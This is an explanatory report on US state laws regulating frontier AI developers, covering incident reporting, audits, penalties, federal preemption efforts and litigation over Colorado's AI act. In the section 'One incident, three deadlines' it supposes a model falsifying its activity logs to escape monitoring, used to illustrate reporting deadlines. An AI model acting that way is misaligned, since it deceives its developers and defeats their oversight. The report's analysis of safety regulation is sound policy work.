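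A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The individual reports are exempt from public disclosure. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that does not identify companies.

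### Whistleblowers, penalties and local rules

Without an independent auditor, California depends heavily on employees to reveal when a developer breaks a promise. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues what they have reasonable cause to believe about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

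If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't.

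SB 53 also displaces city and county rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, if they specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California thus prevented differing local rules on the subject, much as the federal government wants to prevent differing state rules. The legal positions differ, however, because California's cities get their powers from the state, while the states do not get theirs from Congress.

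### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. CSIS reports that earlier versions of the New York bill would have required independent evaluations, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but all of these provisions were later dropped.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a further amendment with legislators. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, replaced the original article with one that repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

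In New York, a large developer's framework must cover the same ten subjects as in California, but it must describe them "in detail". The larger differences are that New York shortens California's deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for later violations, and has no whistleblower protections of its own.

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with that office and paid its share of the costs. The developer must name its main owners and contacts in the statement and renew it at least every two years. This requirement resembles a license, but the office cannot reject a statement on the grounds that a model is unsafe. A developer that fails to file faces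 a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The office can also write rules, and it may consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so the two states' laws could diverge without a vote in either legislature.

### Illinois's SB 315 and the independent audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its requirements for incident reporting, transparency reports and an annual disclosure statement take effect on January 1, 2027, and those for the framework and audits take effect on January 1, 2028. A developer that operates in California already needs a framework, so the later framework date gives it little relief.

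From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Illinois act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this duty as having no equivalent in California or New York.

The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and may see the unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to make public a redacted version of the report, along with a summary.

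In the earlier example, an Illinois auditor could discover that the California lab had skipped its promised test for biological weapons. But the audit concerns compliance, so an auditor could not fail a company for having too weak a framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient even though the fee cannot depend on the findings.

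The Illinois law otherwise combines features of the other two. It has a 72-hour deadline and penalties of up to $3 million, like New York's, and it protects whistleblowers, like California's. It also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago and other cities cannot add their own rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
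| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Documents | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Same, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit report |
| Reportable incidents | Weight theft or loss of control causing injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same |
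| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
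| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose the California lab offers a frontier model in all three states. At 9:00 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that a copy used inside the company has been falsifying its activity logs to escape monitoring. They were not testing for this behavior, and they conclude that it materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is in imminent danger. The model's behavior is a critical safety incident under all three laws.

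- **New York** must receive a report within 72 hours, by 9:00 a.m. on Thursday, March 4.
- **Illinois** has the same deadline, but the lab must report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general.
- **California** must receive a report within 15 days, by Tuesday, March 16.

CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day reporting deadline, but the enacted law sets a 72-hour deadline. A company that relied on the CSIS list could report to Illinois up to 12 days late.

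The 72 hours may also start earlier than the company expects. In Illinois they start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's text gives two starting points, a reasonable belief or a firm determination, and has no rule for which prevails. If the engineers had seen strong evidence at 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 26, and confirmed it on Monday morning, the Illinois deadline would be 5:00 p.m. that Monday. A cautious lab would use the same deadline for New York.

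The lab would probably write one report and send it to all the offices by the earliest deadline. The three laws require much the same content: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. They also allow the developer to amend the report later. California's longer deadline would therefore be of little use to a lab that also operates in the other two states, but the lab could still comply with all three laws. If the engineers had found an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws would have required the lab to alert an appropriate authority by 9:00 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2.

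### Meeting a state duty through a federal standard

Each law also lets developers follow a federal standard in place of some or all of the state's own requirements. A state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as the standard, and a developer then declares to the agency that it will follow it. The state treats meeting that standard as meeting the corresponding state duty, and failing to meet it as a violation of the state law.

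California and New York let a lab follow a federal standard in place of state rules only for incident reporting. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office may, but need not, designate such a standard by regulation. Even then, the lab must still publish its framework and transparency reports and file its summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

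Under California's clause, a developer could report an incident to a federal agency and never tell the state. New York prevents this by requiring the developer to send the state a copy of the report at the same time.

Illinois's clause covers the whole act and directs the state's emergency agency to designate qualifying federal standards on its website. Its conditions are harder to meet, because a federal standard must require incident reporting and independent audits equivalent to Illinois's and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. A federal law copied from SB 53 would not qualify, because SB 53 requires no audits.

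If Congress set the ten-day deadline used as an example in Section 1, California could accept the federal report, because ten days is stricter than its own 15. New York and Illinois would have difficulty calling ten days equivalent to their 72 hours, so the lab would have to keep meeting their deadline unless Congress had barred states from requiring faster reports.

These clauses reduce the risk of conflict by removing duplicate reporting, which is the main burden of overlap. They also weaken an argument for obstacle preemption, since a state that accepts compliance with a federal standard can hardly be frustrating that standard. Because a guidance document can qualify as such a standard, a state could designate a voluntary federal protocol and then enforce it against developers that had chosen it.

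The clauses cannot settle a dispute over how much regulation there should be, because all three states will accept a federal standard only if it is about as strict as their own, and the Trump administration wants lighter rules. The states have also had little to designate. Congress has enacted no incident-reporting law for frontier models. According to CSIS, the administration's voluntary framework of June 2026 gives the government early access to models. Early access alone would not meet the states' conditions.

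SB 53 also yields to federal law in other ways. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal entity, so a lab with a confidential defense contract could follow the contract. It also does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause already has that effect, but together with a severability clause, the provision indicates that a court should strike only the preempted part. Developers may also redact published documents to comply with federal law, which removes another situation in which complying with both state and federal law could be impossible.

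### How far the three laws differ

Lawyers who compared the state laws reached different conclusions about how uniform they are. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that they share one core template and form a common state-level model for regulating frontier developers. Levi and his colleagues at the law firm Skadden wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the laws' common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

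The statutes mostly support the view that the laws follow one template. They share the computing threshold, the revenue threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of incident and the ten subjects of the framework. In the terms of section 1, the three laws overlap, but a developer can comply with all of them because no state forbids what another requires. It could run a single program that combined the strictest rule on each point, with a detailed framework, machine-readable summaries (an Illinois requirement), reports within 72 hours, protection for whistleblowers and a yearly audit.

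The audit is the largest substantive difference because it gives an outsider regular access to evidence that the other two states would see only after an incident, a leak or a lawsuit. New York's power to write new rules could become just as important, depending on how its office uses it. The other differences, in deadlines, filings and fees, add costs that are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

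CSIS attributes the similarity to coordination among state legislators and to the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups helping to draft rules in several places. It also describes a "lock-in effect" from SB 53: after the strictest proposals had failed, California enacted a version that industry could accept, and other states moved quickly toward it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's amendment a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

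### The case for a de facto national standard

The frontier-model laws are well suited to creating a de facto national standard, a rule that companies follow across the country although no national law requires it. A lab usually trains one model and offers it everywhere, and a framework on its website is available in every state. New York's act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so a lab cannot avoid it by basing itself elsewhere. Companies also gain little by preparing a separate version for each state, because the laws are equally strict on the main points.

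Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that SB 315 furthered a push for a national framework driven by the states. The Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier provisions of a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, closely track the three state laws.

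The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, took a more cautious view in September 2025. It found that no single state was about to set national policy "across the AI stack", and that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not materialized. New York and Illinois had not yet followed California, but the point about the AI stack still holds, because the shared template covers the development of the most powerful models and leaves hiring tools, chatbots and other uses to separate laws.

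The standard is also incomplete, because only Illinois requires an audit and its first audits are more than a year away. CSIS reports that Michigan is considering a bill with different thresholds that would also require independent evaluations. If it passed unchanged, developers would face a second standard, but CSIS thinks the bill may lose its distinctive features, as earlier bills did.

Critics object that a national standard should not come from a state legislature. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that state experiments work best when their effects stay inside the state. His main example was California's regulation of automated decisions, which he said forced national companies to re-engineer their products. The frontier laws are less intrusive, because they mostly require companies to publish documents and keep the promises in them. But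 the objection still applies to them, because voters in Texas have no say over the California legislators who wrote the template.

Some supporters of regulation have the opposite worry, that Congress will adopt the template and require nothing more. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the California expert report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". Because SB 53 is a state law, Illinois was free to add audits, which a federal ceiling with the same text would have prevented.

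## May 2025 to March 2026: the failed moratorium and the executive order against state AI laws

The first federal attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted its frontier-model law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium, rejected it in July, and left a second version out of the annual defense bill in December. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which pursues much the same aim through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements. A year later, the Commerce Department appeared not to have published the list of state laws that much of the order depends on. No state appears to have lost federal money over an AI law, but Louisiana legislators had withdrawn three bills because they feared such a loss.

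### The moratorium in the House

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 to 214. One provision would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing almost any law that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

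Under the moratorium, Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 act against the Texas vendor or the Denver employer, and New York City could not have required bias audits. A rejected applicant could still have sued under an ordinary discrimination law. If California had enacted SB 53 anyway, it could not have enforced the law until 2035.

The House bill included no federal rules to replace the state ones, and the House had debated the moratorium very little. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had known. The bill passed by one vote, so her no vote would have defeated it.

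### The Senate ties the moratorium to broadband money

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority but excludes provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental. A plain ban on state laws would probably have been excluded. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the program.

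Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. A revised text added $500 million to the BEAD program, about 1.2% of its budget, and made the moratorium a condition of receiving that money. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition could also apply to the rest of BEAD's funding, because NTIA could cancel its existing commitments to states and attach the moratorium when it committed the money again.

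The drafters changed the text again. The Institute for Law & AI's *The AI moratorium* concluded that the new wording closed this route, so a state could avoid the moratorium by declining its share of the new $500 million. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, still read the revised language as a threat to the whole program. Divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, the $500 million came to about $9 million each, which many states could have turned down. The whole fund came to about $758 million each, which very few could have turned down.

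The Institute for Law & AI noted that under the optional version, wealthy states such as California and New York could refuse the money and keep regulating, while poorer and more rural states might accept it. The moratorium would then not have applied in the states whose laws the industry most wanted to stop.

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The moratorium failed because some Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and state laws on children's online safety. In late June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt such laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use this phrase to challenge the laws the deal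 was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew her support and proposed deleting the provision.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, since Cruz himself voted for deletion once the compromise had collapsed, and several other senators who did so still wanted a national standard. But the vote showed that even the Republican majority would not unite behind a moratorium without accompanying federal rules.

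### The second attempt, in the defense bill

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. That month, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

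Members of both parties objected again, and negotiators left preemption out of the final bill. The House passed the bill on December 10, and Trump signed his executive order the next day.

### The arguments over a single national rule

Differing state rules cost small companies the most relative to their revenue, because much of the expense of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose each new state law on hiring software costs a vendor $50,000 in legal review and record-keeping. Ten such laws would cost $500,000, which is 10% of revenue for a vendor that takes in $5 million a year and 0.05% for a rival that takes in $1 billion. The number of AI-related laws enacted by states also rose by over 50% in 2025, to 145, according to S&P Global, which used figures from the tracking firm MultiState.ai. Most companies have to follow only a fraction of these laws, but they must still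 find out which ones apply to them.

Supporters of preemption also see state AI laws as a threat to national competitiveness. In a letter to the Commerce Department released by Evans's office, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York warned that the country risked ceding economic growth and AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party. Because the frontier-model laws that states have enacted rely on disclosure, this argument is weaker against them than it would be against a law that delayed the release of frontier models.

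Supporters also object, as Neil Chilson did, that one state's rules for a lab affect people in every other state. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) concluded that Congress should govern the national AI market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules. Their division is still a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle who should govern the national market while Congress does nothing.

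Opponents of the moratorium objected mainly to that gap. Evans and Langworthy answered that laws of general applicability already protect consumers from many AI risks. They are partly right about discrimination, but an applicant can use a general discrimination law only if she suspects something went wrong, and without a notice requirement she may never learn that software ranked her. No general consumer law requires a lab to publish its plan for limiting catastrophic risks.

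The moratorium would have lasted ten years, four times as long as the period between OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the House vote.

Many conservatives also appealed to federalism, arguing that states answer to their own voters and can try out rules before Congress imposes one on everybody. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, examined 276 AI-related bills that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Its *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) presents them as evidence of what Americans want rather than as a "patchwork".

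The America First Policy Institute, an ally of the president that supports a federal framework, wants Congress to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Much of SB 53 would be acceptable by that standard. Many people on both sides could therefore accept some national rule. They disagree about how strict it should be, and about whether states should have to stop regulating before it exists.

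### What Executive Order 14365 told officials to do

The order gives federal officials seven tasks. Its text in the Federal Register cites a specific statute for only three of them.

| Task | Official responsible | Deadline | Statute cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to sue over state AI laws | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | None |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | The law setting out NTIA's functions |
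| Bar states with listed laws from some broadband money | Commerce secretary, through NTIA | March 11, 2026 | The law that created BEAD |
| Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | All agencies | None | None |
| Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | None |
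| Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission Act |
| Recommend legislation to Congress | The president's advisers on AI and on science | None | None |

### The AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi met the first deadline a day early. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum of January 9, put the attorney general or a designee in charge of the task force. Its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government in the Supreme Court.

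The task force relies on the Justice Department's ordinary power to litigate on behalf of the United States, which nobody seriously disputes. The order directs the task force to challenge laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy, but a judge cannot strike down a law on that ground. The memorandum lists two legal grounds, unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations. The second is of little use because few existing federal regulations deal with AI.

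Lawsuits are also slow. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, pointed out that each suit can challenge only one law. In April 2026 the department joined a suit that the AI company xAI had filed against Colorado, and the state agreed to pause enforcement of its original act. Jung expects the department to have a harder time in cases it brings without a private plaintiff.

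### The Commerce Department's list

The Commerce Department's list matters because it would trigger the broadband condition and start the FCC's 90-day clock, and it could give the task force laws to challenge. The department can't cancel state laws itself under the statute that the order cites, which concerns NTIA's work on communications policy.

The order requires the department to identify at least two kinds of state law. The first is laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", which is how the administration describes rules against algorithmic discrimination. The second is laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This could include the frontier-model laws, which depend on disclosure.

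Outsiders tried to predict or influence which laws would be on the list. The Institute for Law & AI presumed that it would include Colorado's original act. A source quoted by S&P Global named Illinois's law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, as another likely target. Evans and Langworthy wanted New York's RAISE Act on the list because they thought it made the state a "de facto national regulator". California had the most to lose overall. It had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

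The department did not publish the list by the March 11 deadline. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had still not completed or announced it, and on June 22 Jung found it still unpublished. In September the department had not yet told states which of them it would bar from broadband money, a decision that depends on the list. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published the list.

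The department may have found it hard to define an "onerous" law. In February, NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency was trying to narrow the definition. In May, Colorado also replaced the law that the order criticizes by name. A narrow list would now have to leave that law out, while a broad one could include laws that Republican states passed.

### The broadband condition

The order threatens only BEAD's "non-deployment funds", the money left after states have paid for building networks. NTIA expects these funds to total about $21 billion, nearly half the program, partly because the administration steered states toward cheaper technologies. That is an average of about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories. States hope to spend it on projects such as training workers and connecting schools and libraries.

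The main legal objection is that Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add only the conditions that a statute allows. The BEAD statute lists permitted uses of the money and does not mention state AI laws. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) reminded NTIA in March that Congress had intended a broad range of uses. The order limits the condition to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which could be very little.

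Even when Congress sets conditions on grants, they must be clear and relate to the purpose of the spending, the Supreme Court said in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Apparently to establish that relationship, the order directs the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that use fast networks. The connection is weak, since a Colorado rule on notifying job applicants, for example, does not make it harder to lay fiber in a rural county.

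No state appears to have lost non-deployment funds because of an AI law, since NTIA had not issued the guidance that would release them. In September 2026, NTIA assigned part of the money to a new round of construction and postponed decisions on other uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, had promised guidance on those uses by the end of the summer, but the agency then announced that the guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

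Six senators, including Democrats, Republicans and an independent, pressed NTIA again about BEAD non-deployment funds on September 30 (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). In November, NTIA sent states their lists of locations for the new construction round, and *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026) reported that states would have about three months to settle challenges.

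The delay hurts states regardless of their AI laws. New Mexico was waiting for $293 million in federal broadband funding, about 43% of its total, according to News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding*. The state's broadband office reviewed state laws because of the order, although nobody could yet tell it what "onerous" meant.

That uncertainty has stopped legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026) reports that two legislators gave up three AI bills that spring after hearing that the administration opposed them. One bill would have regulated insurers' use of AI. Another would have protected musicians from AI imitations, a cause Blackburn had fought for in the Senate, and the third would have required employers to disclose their use of AI automation. Vincent Cox, the Republican who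 had proposed two of the bills, said he liked them but that "our rural parishes need broadband".

Louisiana was not typical. This kind of threat works best on a state that needs the money and has not yet passed its law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI despite it. New York and Illinois both completed their frontier-model laws after the order.

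NTIA has already used BEAD to restrain other state laws. Its "Condition 50" bars a state that accepts the money from enforcing its own broadband rules for 14 years against any internet provider that receives a share. The condition also covers future laws (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). California accepted $1.4 billion in November 2026 but still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which stop providers from favoring some internet traffic (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026).

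The order proposes something similar to Condition 50 for other discretionary grants, although Condition 50 itself does not concern AI laws. It tells agencies to consider whether they can require a state with a disfavored AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. If California signed one, SB 53 would remain law, but the state could not penalize a lab for violating it during that time. Whether an agency may require such an agreement depends on the statute behind each grant, so states would have to challenge the requirement program by program.

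### The FCC and the FTC

The order asks the FCC to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would most directly affect the frontier-model laws. If the FCC validly set a short list of disclosures as the most that states could require, a lab could stop publishing the longer frameworks that California and New York require.

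The FCC may lack jurisdiction over AI models. Congress gave it power over communications by wire, radio and satellite, and an AI model is not obviously any of these, even when people reach it through the internet. The order cites no statute that would extend that power to AI models. The FCC has also lost a preemption case over state laws that did concern communications networks. In 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, an appeals court overturned its attempt to preempt laws in Tennessee and North Carolina that restricted city-owned broadband networks.

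The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding. Its 90 days to do so start when the Commerce Department publishes its list, which the department has not done. If the department had published the list on time, the deadline would have been June 9, 2026. The commission could act without the list, but it would still need to find a source of authority.

The FTC has firmer statutory ground, because Congress did give it power over deceptive business practices. The order directed it to explain when that power overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Commentators have called the underlying theory untested, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The FTC missed its March deadline and in July proposed a statement warning developers about changing their models' outputs to satisfy state law without telling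 users, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

### The White House framework of March 20, 2026

The request for legislation has the soundest legal basis of any part of the order, because Congress can preempt state laws and the president may recommend that it do so. The difficulty is political, since Congress had just declined twice to preempt state AI laws. To reduce opposition, the order barred the recommendation from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most aspects of data centers and computing infrastructure, or on how state governments buy and use AI.

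These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, not to the task force or the Commerce Department's list. The department could in principle list a child-safety law that the president had promised not to ask Congress to displace.

The White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (quoted in Jung). States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate. They also could not unduly burden people who use AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers for others' unlawful use of their models.

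States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child protection. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and control of their own governments' use of AI.

This would probably displace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate the companies that develop frontier models. The effect on hiring software is harder to predict. Colorado could still apply its general ban on job discrimination to the Denver employer. A requirement to notify applicants about AI would be more vulnerable to preemption, because an employer who ranks résumés by hand has no such duty, and a company could call the difference an undue burden. The framework does not define "undue burden", and a similar phrase had helped defeat the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz nine months earlier.

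The framework improved on the moratorium by proposing some federal rules, for example to protect children. But it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, and it included no equivalent of the published safety plans and incident reports that the frontier-model laws require. It therefore left the main objection to the moratorium unanswered for catastrophic risks.

Blackburn released her own draft bill the same month. Jung reports that it would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions, a narrower approach than suspending nearly all state AI laws. Debate over how much state law to preempt continued through the year. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* covers a December 2026 event where a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views.

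## 2026: constitutional challenges to state AI laws in court

The court has not ruled on the merits of *xAI v. Weiser*, the first lawsuit in which the Trump administration challenged a state AI law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Within days, all three parties had agreed to pause enforcement while Colorado reconsidered its AI law. Challengers could still use some of the arguments in the case against other states' laws, including the frontier-model laws. Federal courts in California have begun to rule on how far a state can force companies to publish information about their products and risks.

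### The suit and the pause

In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, xAI asked a federal court in Denver to declare Colorado's original act unconstitutional and to bar Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing it against the company. A violation could have cost up to $20,000. xAI argued that its general-purpose model, Grok, was a "high-risk" system under the act because customers could use it to screen résumés, process mortgage documents or draft hospital discharge summaries. Two of the complaint's six counts concern free speech, two interstate commerce, one vagueness and one equal protection. None is based on a claim that federal law preempts the act.

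The Justice Department asked to join on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States may join any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The department's own complaint relies only on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

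The executive order gave the Justice Department no basis for a preemption claim, so the department did not argue preemption, the ground on which a federal policy would most directly defeat a state law. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at Jenner & Block (2026) add in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint does not mention effects on interstate commerce either. The January memorandum that created the AI Litigation Task Force had listed two grounds, preemption and interstate commerce.

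Colorado agreed to a pause rather than fight the case. Weiser had called the act "really problematic" the previous August, and the parties told the court that legislators might replace it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on April 27 because a pause would save the parties and the court time and money. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional.

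The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, requires xAI to request a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the original act or its replacement. The attorney general may not open an investigation or bring a case until the court rules on that request. Even then, the attorney general may not pursue violations that occurred before the ruling or within 14 days after it.

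If Colorado adopted final rules on February 1, 2027, xAI would have until March 1 to request an injunction. If the judge denied the request on June 1, the attorney general could pursue only violations that occurred after June 15, more than five months after the replacement law takes effect. The order sets no deadline for the rules, so a delay in adopting them would prolong the pause in enforcement.

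It is less clear whom the order protects. It bars enforcement over "alleged violations" without limiting the ban to xAI, so its wording would also protect the Texas vendor and the Denver employer, but Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting only xAI. A company that is not a party to the case would take a risk by relying on the broader reading.

As of November 16, 2026, the docket contained no request for an injunction. The only filing since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The order also suspended Colorado's deadline to answer the complaint, so the state has not yet presented a defense. Earlier cases suggest what its lawyers could argue.

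### Whether the act restricted speech

A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. A law that regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally faces a much easier test.

xAI argues that training a model is a form of expression, like designing a video game or choosing which posts to show on a social network. To prevent algorithmic discrimination, it says, it would have to retrain Grok, restrict its answers or change its training data. One technique in the research literature is to add "she worked as an engineer" to data that already contains "he worked as an engineer". xAI also argues that Colorado favored one viewpoint, because the act restricted unequal results but exempted some efforts to increase diversity.

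Colorado's best reply is that the act regulated decisions about people. An employer that rejects a woman because of her sex discriminates, even if it does so in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a regulation of speech. By the same reasoning, the Texas vendor's ranking of job applicants would be part of the hiring process.

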